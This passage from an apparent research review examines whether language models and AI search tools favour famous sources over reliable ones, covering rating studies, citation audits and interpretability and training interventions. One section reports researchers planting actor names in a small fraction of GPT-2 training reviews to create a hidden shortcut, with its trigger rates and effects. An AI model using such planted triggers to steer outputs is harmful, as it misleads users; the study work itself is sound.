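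Second, rank correlations within each group cannot detect a bonus that a model gives to all popular sites. If a model added 0.2 to the score of every site in the most popular group, the order of those sites would stay the same, and so would its correlation with the experts' ratings. To find such a bonus, the researchers would have to compare the models' scores for popular and obscure sites with equal expert ratings. Their published data should make this possible.

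Some models also invented ratings. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 randomly chosen sites and found two kinds of clear error. Models sometimes rated a site they had failed to identify, and sometimes confused a site with another organisation. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which uses aldf.org. An obscure site could therefore get the reputation of a better-known one with a similar address.

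Smaller models usually made more of these errors than larger ones from the same company. The Llama models rated more sites than the others, but they and the Gemini models also made more errors in general. Invented ratings are probably more common for obscure sites, since a model has less information about them, but the study does not report these errors by site popularity.

### Well-known outlets in three countries

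Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on 27 American and 20 German outlets. All three agreed closely with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, but less closely and less consistently with public opinion.

The researchers included only outlets that existing opinion surveys covered, so the study cannot show whether this agreement extends to little-known ones. But the selection makes it easier to separate reliability from fame, because all 47 outlets were prominent and their reliability varied. The experts rated 20 of them high for factual reporting, 15 medium and 12 low, so a model could not have matched these ratings closely just by recognising that an outlet was well known.

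GPT-OSS might, however, have memorised the ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a site that rates political bias, appeared in 1.8% of its explanations. A model that has memorised an outlet's rating can agree with the experts without being able to judge a new outlet. The true share of memorised ratings could be higher, because an explanation may leave out where the model learned something.

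Refusal is an imperfect measure of an outlet's obscurity, because GPT-OSS sometimes refused to rate even these prominent outlets. It initially failed to give a valid rating for 8.7% of prompts, sometimes because it lacked knowledge and sometimes because of its safety rules. Llama always gave a valid rating.

In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) tested nine models on Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with the average ratings of 32 people associated with journalism and media studies. With only 20 outlets, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether a typical model agrees with the human ratings. The human ratings were also all between 0.60 and 1.00, which left few large differences for the models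 to detect.

Outlets that are popular in Bangladesh may rarely appear in training text that is mostly English. If larger models often refuse to rate these outlets for lack of information, as the paper's abstract reports, then refusals depend more on how often an outlet appears in that text than on its local popularity. But the introduction reports that larger models rated more outlets, so the evidence is unclear.

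### Good ratings that go unused

As in the SMeL Test, a model can rate sources well and still give the ratings little weight when it chooses between claims. *Whose Facts Win?* compared stated and revealed preferences in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the revealed one and was significantly stronger. In 38, the two pointed in opposite directions.

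A model's stated and revealed preferences can differ in strength even if they reflect the same opinion. For example, the name of the better source might add 0.5 to the log-odds in its favour. If the prompt contains only two names and the model always gives its most probable answer, this advantage decides every comparison. If the names are instead attached to two articles, and one article's wording gives it an advantage of 1, that article wins by 1.5 with the better name and by 0.5 with the worse one. The model would then have a perfectly consistent stated preference and no visible revealed preference, although the name had the same effect in both tasks.

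This can explain a weaker revealed preference but not a reversed one. A reversal requires the task itself to change how the model uses the source. Perhaps a direct question about credibility prompts the model to retrieve information about an outlet's record, while a question about a date of birth does not.

An outlet's name can also influence models too much. Khan and colleagues collected three articles on each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlet labels, many models' choices shifted with them. Articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about the outlets and judge only the articles had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

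The same researchers had more success when they told a model what to look for. When they asked GPT-4.1 nano to choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to choose by price. Asking a model to weigh reliability might work better than asking it to disregard a name. But the price was printed in the prompt, and most of the sellers were little known, so the model had few learned associations to overcome.

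## Observation of deployed systems: which sources and products they name

In the experiments on choices and ratings, researchers decided which sources a model saw. An AI search tool, such as ChatGPT with web search, instead finds sources by searching the web, often turning the user's question into several queries. A search engine looks for matches in its index of stored web pages and returns a ranked list. The model then writes an answer from some of these pages and cites them. Famous sites can gain or lose an advantage at each step, but outside researchers usually see only the question, the answer and the citations.

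### How popular the cited sites are

Most comparisons have found that AI search tools cite less popular sites than ordinary search does, although the differences are often small. If models strongly preferred famous sites and nothing else differed, the AI tools would cite more popular sites instead.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, September 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI tools on 4,706 queries. It measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of websites. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the top million, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI tools. The top thousand accounted for 38% of the sites in the ordinary results and 34% of those in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results.

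GPT-4o was an exception when it could choose whether to search. The ranked sites it cited then had a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary search and 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar. But it cited less than one page per query on average, so this median covers only the minority of questions for which it cited anything.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 55,936 queries, mostly from trending topics and related questions in the United States. The table gives the median Tranco rank of the sites each system returned.

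| System | Type | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI | 713 |
| Google | ordinary | 746 |
| Perplexity | AI | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | AI | 1,809 |
| Bing | ordinary | 2,412 |
| Grok | AI | 2,507 |
| Gemini | AI | 3,805 |
| Copilot | AI | 3,912 |

The paper concludes that all the AI tools except ChatGPT return less popular sites than ordinary search. The medians support this only in comparison with Google, because Perplexity and AI Mode returned more popular sites than Bing did.

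Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, analysed 7,439 queries from December 2025 for which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash all returned sources. Sites in the top thousand made up 37.8% of all sources for ordinary search, about 36.5% for AI Overviews and 27.9% for Gemini. The gap between ordinary search and the two AI systems was larger among first-listed sources, where the figures were 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6%.

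Tranco ranks whole websites, so a YouTube video by an unknown person counts as a very popular source. AI Overviews and Gemini both cited YouTube more often than ordinary search did, so these figures may understate how often the two systems relied on little-known authors.

The less popular sites were not more reliable on average. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check for about half of the sources. Among the rated sources, 10.6% of those in ordinary search had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Some obscure sources may not have human authors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search citations, found that 28% of 6,258 cited domains had at least one page that a detector classed as AI-generated, although such detectors make mistakes.

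### Concentrated citations with a long tail

News citations can be highly concentrated. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models. They were collected between March and May 2025 on a website where users compared two AI answers to their own questions. About 9% of the citations led to news sites. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

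Heavy citation of a few sites is consistent with the evidence that AI tools reach less popular sites. Suppose a search engine and an AI tool each provide 100 links. The search engine links twice to each of 50 sites, 20 of which are among the thousand most popular. The AI tool links 30 times to one famous site and once to each of 70 obscure sites. Then 30% of the AI tool's links lead to the top thousand, compared with 40% of the search engine's, but the AI tool's most-cited site gets 30% of its links, while no site gets more than 2% of the search engine's.

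How concentrated citations appear also depends on the measure used. Both Yang and Zhang et al. used the Gini index, which is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of them. In Yang's data, Perplexity had a higher index than Google (0.77 compared with 0.69), although its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cited 1,430 news sites, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881. The large number of rarely cited sites raised Perplexity's index.

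Zhang and colleagues found a lower Gini index for every AI tool than for ordinary search. Yang had no ordinary search results for comparison and counted only news, so the two studies do not conflict. The AI tools' shorter lists of sources may also partly explain the lower values, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for Gemini and Grok. For example, a tool that cites five different sites once each has an index of 0, the minimum.

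*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares news citations with visits to the same outlets in 76 countries. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. In the example of the 100 links, the index is 50 × 2² = 200 for the search engine and 30² + 70 × 1² = 970 for the AI tool. In the typical country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as visits for Grok, 1.35 times for ChatGPT and 2.08 times for Gemini. Carragher and Carley caution that some of this difference may be unavoidable, because AI tools cite only a few sources per answer.

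The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of the 76 countries. The median rank correlation was 0.51 between visits and one tool's citations, and 0.65 between the citations of two tools. If visits were all that the tools' rankings had in common, two tools should correlate at only about 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26. Controlling for visits, the correlation between two tools is still about (0.65 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.53.

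The tools therefore share some basis for choosing outlets besides audience size. They may favour outlets mentioned often in similar training text, which would fit a shortcut based on exposure. They may also favour reliable outlets or use similar search indexes. The language of the prompts could matter too, because these citation counts came from English prompts, which probably favour English-language outlets in countries where most people read the news in another language.

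### Causes outside the model

The clearest cause unrelated to a model's preferences is access to the pages. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited. All of them blocked Google-Extended, the setting that lets a website refuse Gemini the use of its content. Such blocking makes Gemini's sources look less popular regardless of the model's preferences. But it does not explain the whole difference, because Gemini and AI Overviews were still less likely than ordinary search to cite popular sites in a regression that accounted for blocking and the type of website.

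AI companies pay some publishers for the use of their articles, and a tool may then find or display those articles more often. Reuters, the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and Axios together received nearly half of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Yang did not test whether licensing contributed to this. Researchers could do so by comparing how each outlet's share of citations changed after an agreement with the change over the same period at similar outlets that had none.

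Zhang and colleagues looked at sites that both an AI tool and an ordinary search engine returned for the same query. These sites ranked first in the ordinary results 23.3% of the time for Bing and 14.5% for Google, compared with roughly 10% if the matches had been spread evenly over ten results. The model may favour whatever it reads first, as smaller models did when comparing rivers and cities, or the first result may be the most relevant.

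Even two ordinary search engines can return very different sites. On a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's results were less similar to Bing's than to the sources of AI Overviews or Gemini. A difference between an AI tool's sources and Google's results is therefore not evidence that a language model caused it.

Users' questions also affect which outlets appear. Carragher and Carley report that, compared with English prompts, Russian prompts led to about five times as many citations of Russian state-controlled outlets, and Mandarin prompts led to 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets. In Yang's data, the news site that Google's models cited most was indiatimes.com, which Lin and colleagues' ratings place in the lower-quality group. A popularity shortcut could explain this, but if many users asked about India, the site could also have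 been the most relevant one available.

Reliability could also explain the concentration on famous outlets. Of OpenAI's news citations, 96.2% went to outlets with high quality scores, so a model that selected sources for reliability could also have cited Reuters and the Associated Press very often.

Users did not seem to prefer answers that cited reliable sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets predicted which answer users preferred. Training models on such votes would therefore do little to make them favor reliable outlets. Yang did not test whether users preferred answers that cited popular outlets.

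### References and software named without a search

When a model answers without searching, the index and the retrieval ranking cannot explain which names it produces. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers, with the identities of the cited works removed. They asked it to suggest a reference for each gap. The papers appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists.

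About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions were real publications. Those publications had a median citation count 1,257 higher than the works the human authors had cited in the same places. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for year of publication, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

Newer, larger studies have found the same tendency. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently favours highly cited papers. In *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models rewrote citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing, with more than 132,000 citations in total. The models cited popular and older papers too often, especially in sentences that contrasted one work with another. In those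 sentences, human authors more often chose recent, specialised work.

The user's wording can produce a similar pattern. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields. The real publications they named had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in those fields. But the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works, so a model that followed the instructions should have named highly cited ones. The experiment by Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues avoids this problem because the gap in the text determined what kind of work was needed.

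These preferences come from the model, but they need not be a shortcut in judging quality. Every citation repeats a paper's title or authors in another document, so the model has probably encountered a highly cited paper many times and may simply recall it more easily. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model invented references for the gaps where the human authors had cited the least-known works. A model that avoids inventing references might therefore name famous papers more often. In Naser's data, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano invented the smallest shares of their references, 11.4% and 23.3%, and their real references had the highest median citation counts.

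Language models may also be imitating human authors, who already favour highly cited work. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) compared reference lists for 10,000 papers and found that the network of links among GPT-4o's suggestions closely resembles the human one. But imitation alone should not make a model's preference for famous papers stronger than the human preference.

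Models show a similar tendency when they write software. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) reports that they rely heavily on Python and on widely used libraries (collections of ready-made code), and that they may overlook newer or less common libraries that would suit the task better. But popularity is partly a legitimate reason for the choice, because wide use has practical benefits such as compatibility with other people's code. The same is true of films and brands if the user wants something that most people like.

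Naming a paper or a library is also different from accepting a source's claims. A model can recommend a famous paper because it is the standard reference but give its claims no more weight than those of an obscure one.

### Separating the model's choice from retrieval

For tools that search, the share of citations that go to famous sites combines what the search returned with what the model selected. Here are three invented tools, each of which retrieves 100 pages:

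| Tool | Famous pages cited | Obscure pages cited | Famous share of citations | Ratio of citation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 1 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 4 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 33% | 2 |

Tools A and B cite famous sites at the same rate, but only B's model is more likely to cite a page if it comes from a famous site. Tool C's model is also more likely to cite such pages, even though most of the sites it cites are obscure. The finding that AI tools cite less popular sites than Google returns therefore does not rule out that their models favour popular sites.

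Researchers cannot use Google's visible results in place of the missing list of retrieved pages. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were outside Google's top ten results and 27% were outside the top hundred. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of 55,393 queries, which found that nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results.

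Even complete retrieval records would not rule out other explanations for tool B's choices. The famous pages it cited might have been more relevant, more accurate or higher on the list. They might also have been easier to read, since Zhang and colleagues found that the pages AI tools cite have simpler text on average than those from ordinary search.

A citation does not show how much a source influenced the answer. Grossman and colleagues describe an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet happened. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

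To separate the model's effect on citations from the search engine's, researchers could build their own search tool, save every page it retrieves, and test two models with each of two search engines. If the share of citations to famous sources changed with the search engine but not with the model, the difference would probably come from retrieval.

They could then swap the names of famous and obscure sites on the saved pages, as Khan and colleagues did with news articles. They would also shuffle the pages and add accuracy records to some prompts. The pages would need to contradict one another so that the answer, as well as the citations, shows which page the model followed.

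Only the companies can run this test inside their own products, with the index, the licensing agreements and the hidden instructions to the model in place. They could also give auditors a list of the pages retrieved for a sample of queries, including those the model did not cite. Auditors could then calculate the ratio in the last column of the table for real systems, but they would still need the exchanged names to find out why it differs from 1.

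## Interventions: changing the network, the training data or the objective

Several causes could lead a model to give more weight to a famous source, and an intervention can rule some of them out. Researchers change one component of the network, one feature of its training data or the training objective, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the model's decision changes. If it does, the decision depended on what they changed. No published experiment appears to have done this for the fame of a news source alone, but several come close.

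### Credibility associations inside the network

*Brand-as-Memory* tests models that process images and text on screenshots of invented news pages. The researchers placed six neutral articles under the names of eight outlets: the *New York Times*, Reuters, the *Guardian*, the BBC, the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. They asked the models whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". A log-odds of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7.

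In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score ranged from −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (odds of about 100 to 1 against) to 6.32 for the *New York Times* (about 550 to 1 in favour).

The researchers used *activation patching* to find where in the network this difference arises. The model has 28 layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran the model on a *Daily Mail* page and saved the activations at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Then they ran it on a *National Enquirer* page with the same article and layout, and replaced one layer's activations with the saved ones. A transfer of 0 means the score did not change, and 1 means it matched the *Daily Mail* score.

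| Layer | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that the model forms its judgement in layers 19 to 21. A second model, InternVL3-8B, had a similar rise at about the same relative depth. But the transfer has to reach 1 by the final layer, because that layer's activations at the last position determine the answer. The rise from layer 19 shows when information about the outlet arrives at that position. The model may have retrieved the outlet's reputation in earlier layers, at the positions that hold its name.

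To change the judgement directly, the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many separate features. One feature was active for the *National Enquirer*, the *Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*. Adding it to the layer 20 activations for *New York Times* pages lowered the score from 6.25 to 2.62. It also lowered the scores of highly rated outlets not used to find it, including NPR and the Associated Press, at 61% of the original rate. The feature therefore represents something that outlets have in common, and the model uses it to judge them.

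In another test, each article had a well-sourced version and a version with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The table gives the average scores.

| Outlets | Well sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Four highly rated | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| Four poorly rated | −1.00 | −4.21 |

When the outlet and the sourcing conflicted, the model based its answer on the outlet. Adding the feature to the pages of the highly rated outlets reduced the gap between the two groups by 41%, while telling the model to judge only the evidence in the article reduced it by 89%.

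The paper describes the outlet's influence as a reliability failure. This is debatable, because the question was about the source, so a good answer should depend on who the source is. The size of the effect also depends on the question's wording. Scores spanned 10.9 points with the original wording, but only 3.3 to 4.6 points with four other versions. The added feature narrowed the gap by lowering the scores of good outlets, which is not the same as judging outlets more accurately.

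### Fame and reliability in the eight outlets

The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Most of this comes from separating the four highly rated outlets from the four poorly rated ones. A model that made only that separation, and ordered each group at random, would have an expected correlation of 0.76. Among the four poorly rated outlets alone, the correlation is only 0.2, partly because the model scored the *Daily Mail* above the *Sun* and the raters did the reverse. With so few outlets, the 95% confidence interval for the full correlation runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

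*Brand-as-Memory* does not measure fame or control for it. All eight outlets are well known, and their scores differ widely, so fame alone cannot explain the results. InfoWars and Breitbart, which the researchers added later, are also well known but scored even lower than the *National Enquirer*. But the scores would also fit a model that generally rates famous outlets as trustworthy and has memorised the notorious exceptions.

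Page layout is a smaller problem. The highly rated outlets always appeared on a broadsheet page and the others on a tabloid page. The two layouts differed by about 1 point when no outlet was named, while the two groups of outlets differed by 5.79 points.

One result suggests that a famous name does not raise the score wherever it appears. The researchers compared pages by "a contributor" with pages by the American journalist Bob Woodward. In all seven models, the byline had at most about half the effect of the sourcing, and usually much less. But the question was about the news source, so the author had little relevance to the answer.

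The same tools could test the popularity conjecture more directly. Researchers could look for a feature, distinct from the credibility feature, that tracks how often an outlet's name occurs in training text, and then weaken it while the model updates its answers. If updates became smaller for famous outlets, whether reliable or not, and stayed the same for obscure ones, the model's trust in an outlet would depend on the outlet's fame.

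### Actor names in film reviews

In *Brand-as-Memory*, nobody knows exactly what the training text contained about each outlet. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided this problem by creating a shortcut themselves. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones.

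Planted names had a large effect even though only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained one. The model correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% when the researchers inserted the actor planted in the negative training reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when they inserted the actor from the positive ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review whose label conflicted with the inserted name. The effect was weaker but still present when some training reviews with a planted name had the opposite label. With each name in 0.1% of the reviews, and one in five of those labeled the opposite way, accuracy on conflicting reviews fell by 4 points.

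Eshuijs and colleagues then used a form of activation patching to trace the names' influence. Early in the network, the first layer's processing of the name mattered most. Later, a few *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another, used the result to push the answer towards one label. Transferring only the signals along this route from a review with the planted name to one with a random name reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the name also influenced the answer through other routes.

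Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the heads were responsible for much of the shortcut. The remaining loss was 0.8 points for positive reviews and 11.3 for negative ones.

News sources would be a harder case because the planted shortcut consisted of two names in a small model, whereas popularity is a property of thousands of names that appear in many contexts in a large model's training data. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for those that researchers disable. If switching off a component did not reduce a model's trust in famous sites, the shortcut could still exist elsewhere in the network.

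### Tags that mark useful text

Experiments on trained models show which cues they use, but not whether they could have learned better ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn from its training text that one source is more useful than another.

They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Separate lines of text defined these aliases, such as one stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag were always consistent with the answers to the questions, so the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the second tag never were, so an alias defined as Socrates came with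 answers that were wrong for Socrates.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the first tag and some with the second, but no questions. All of these definitions were correct. When asked about the new aliases, the model used the definitions with the first tag more than those with the second. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new random strings.

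How often the model saw each tag cannot explain this result, because each occurred with a quarter of the people in the first stage. Both tags were meaningless strings, so the model could distinguish them only by how well their definitions fitted the answers. The second stage did not reward the model for distinguishing them.

The model also developed something like a reputation shortcut. In another version of the first stage, each tag was accurate for only 95% of its definitions. The model then relied more on wrong definitions with the good tag than on correct definitions with the bad tag, even though the training questions showed which definitions were correct.

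When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. This did not happen when the model trained on both stages together. They also emphasise that they used only toy datasets. Real text has no tag that marks each statement's source so clearly, and a useful source is seldom useful every time.

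The experiment is still the best evidence that a language model can learn reliability when training rewards it. Researchers could test the popularity conjecture with a simple extension, making the less reliable tag ten times as common as the other. This would show whether frequency starts to outweigh usefulness and, if so, how many examples the model needs to correct this.

### Web addresses in pretraining text

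Language models are usually pretrained on documents without their sources. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's web address in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. On ten standard tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without the addresses averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

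Replacing each site's address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7%, so the model needed to know only which documents came from the same site, not what the addresses meant. The addresses may still have helped it learn more from good sites, because it could have learned the quality of each group, just as Pythia learned the usefulness of random tags. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but say the model may instead have organised the text better without learning anything about quality.

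Later experiments fit the second explanation slightly better. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while labels for educational quality made no noticeable difference. If the benefit came from knowing which text was good, these labels should have helped. However, *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only detailed labels speed up training, so the quality labels may have been too coarse. They also rated educational quality rather than factual accuracy.

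Addresses did affect the finished model's answers. When Gao and colleagues put the address of the trivia site factmonster.com before questions that required common sense, the model scored 60.9%, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Across the ten tests, addresses that the researchers invented to suit each task, such as factquizmaster.com, raised the average by half a point. An invented site has no reputation, so the model must have responded to the words in its address.

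These results show that a model can learn what a site's text is like and imitate it, but not that it gives more weight to a reliable site's claims. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same text, one with site addresses and one without, and comparing how much each updates its beliefs in response to claims from real sites.

### Training for the worst-served group

Changing the objective can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without changing the examples. The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background usually matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

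Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group, such as waterbirds on land, has little influence. Suppose one network has a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on everything else, and another has a loss of 0.2 on every group. The averages are about 0.12 and 0.20, so ordinary training would select the first network. *Group-robust training* minimises the highest average loss of any group, which is 2.0 for the first network and 0.2 for the second, so it would select the second network.

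Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with both objectives. The table gives its test accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Training settings | Ordinary objective | Group-robust objective |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Average accuracy was between 93% and 98% in all six cases, so it would not have revealed the problem. The 6.7% figure fits the two-cue calculation, in which the model got every conflict case wrong early in training.

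With the usual settings, the group-robust objective raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but it brought no improvement on the face data and almost none on the sentence pairs. The paper's statement that the objective brings no improvement under these settings is therefore wrong for Waterbirds. The objective has limited influence here because the networks eventually get almost every training example right, including the 56 exceptions, so the loss is close to zero in every group and no worst group is left to improve. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising the exceptions, so the objective continues to act on them.

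The method also helped BERT with natural language inference, where words such as "never" suggest a contradiction. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group was 77.7%, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training with the usual settings. Average accuracy was about one point lower.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group-robust training changes the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes retraining only the last layer, which turns image features into a decision. Researchers first train the network normally, then retrain that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

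This can work because a network may learn the intended signal but not use it when the cues conflict. The paper tested this by reversing the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. The network identified the background accurately in pictures without a bird, but did badly when the bird and the background conflicted.

In a later test, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), retraining the last layer raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55%. The 92.55% isn't directly comparable with the 86.0% from group-robust training, because the original networks differed. On a dataset of skin lesion photographs, some of which included a patch, retraining raised accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy for benign lesions without one fell considerably.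 The paper questions whether retraining removes every unwanted feature from the decision, even when accuracy for the worst group improves.

Similarly, many models can rate outlets fairly well but make little use of those ratings. If the knowledge is already there, a small change might make a model use it. But a language model's last layer helps produce every word the model writes, so retraining that layer would affect far more than trust in sources.

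Both methods require identifying the shortcut first, or at least having data that exposes it. Group-robust training needs a group label for every training example, which here means the type of bird and the background. Last-layer retraining needs pictures in which the two are unrelated. Neither method could have worked if every waterbird in the data had been on water and every landbird on land.

### Exchanging trust labels during training

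*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes the most relevant attempt to change how language models use source credibility. The models received a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled with its source's trustworthiness. They had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient, report their confidence, and indicate whether they needed to search further.

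Su and colleagues wanted the labels to affect the model's confidence and search request, but not its verdict. They tested this by swapping "high" and "low" trust labels while leaving the evidence and source names unchanged. In one case, a model accepted a claim about deportations based on figures from a US government site. When they changed the site's label from high to low trust, the model rated the same figures insufficient.

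Swapping the labels changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of changed verdicts in the 8-billion-parameter model from 10.5% to 15.0% on the main test, although the labels were not part of the reward.

The training data may have contributed to the increase in changed verdicts, since the evidence refuted every training claim that had a low-trust source. But if the model had simply learned to reject such claims, it should have switched more often between "supports" and "refutes". Those switches instead fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the whole increase came from changes to or from "insufficient".

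To reduce the effect, Su and colleagues trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. At 4 billion parameters, the training reduced the share of changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six test settings without lowering accuracy. At 8 billion parameters, it had no detectable effect, so it is uncertain whether the method would work on much larger models.

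In this experiment the trust label is the cue that the verdict should ignore, but ignoring it is not always the right goal. When two sources contradict each other and neither gives evidence, a better record is a good reason to prefer one of them. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible. Earlier methods they cite have the opposite aim and give models credibility scores so that the models rely less on poor sources. The fine-tuning in *Whose Facts Win?* was also meant to preserve source preferences while reducing the effect of repetition.

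Training on paired examples could be adapted to popularity. One set of pairs would swap the names of a famous and an obscure outlet that are equally reliable, and reward the same answer both times. A second set would keep the names and swap the outlets' accuracy records, so the better answer changes. The second set is needed because training on the first alone could teach a model to ignore sources altogether.

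### What balancing popularity against reliability would require

To apply group-robust training to news sources, researchers would need four groups of sites: popular and reliable, popular and unreliable, obscure and reliable, and obscure and unreliable. They would also need fact-checked claims from each group.

The claims used by Ashkinaze and colleagues would be unsuitable for training, because they were false equally often for reliable and unreliable sites and would teach a model that reliability doesn't matter. In training data, accuracy has to depend on reliability and not on popularity. For example, if reliable and unreliable sites were each divided into a popular and an obscure group, and each group supplied 1,000 claims, 950 could be true in each reliable group and 550 in each unreliable group. Popular and obscure sites would then both be right 75% of the time, so popularity would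 not predict whether a claim was true.

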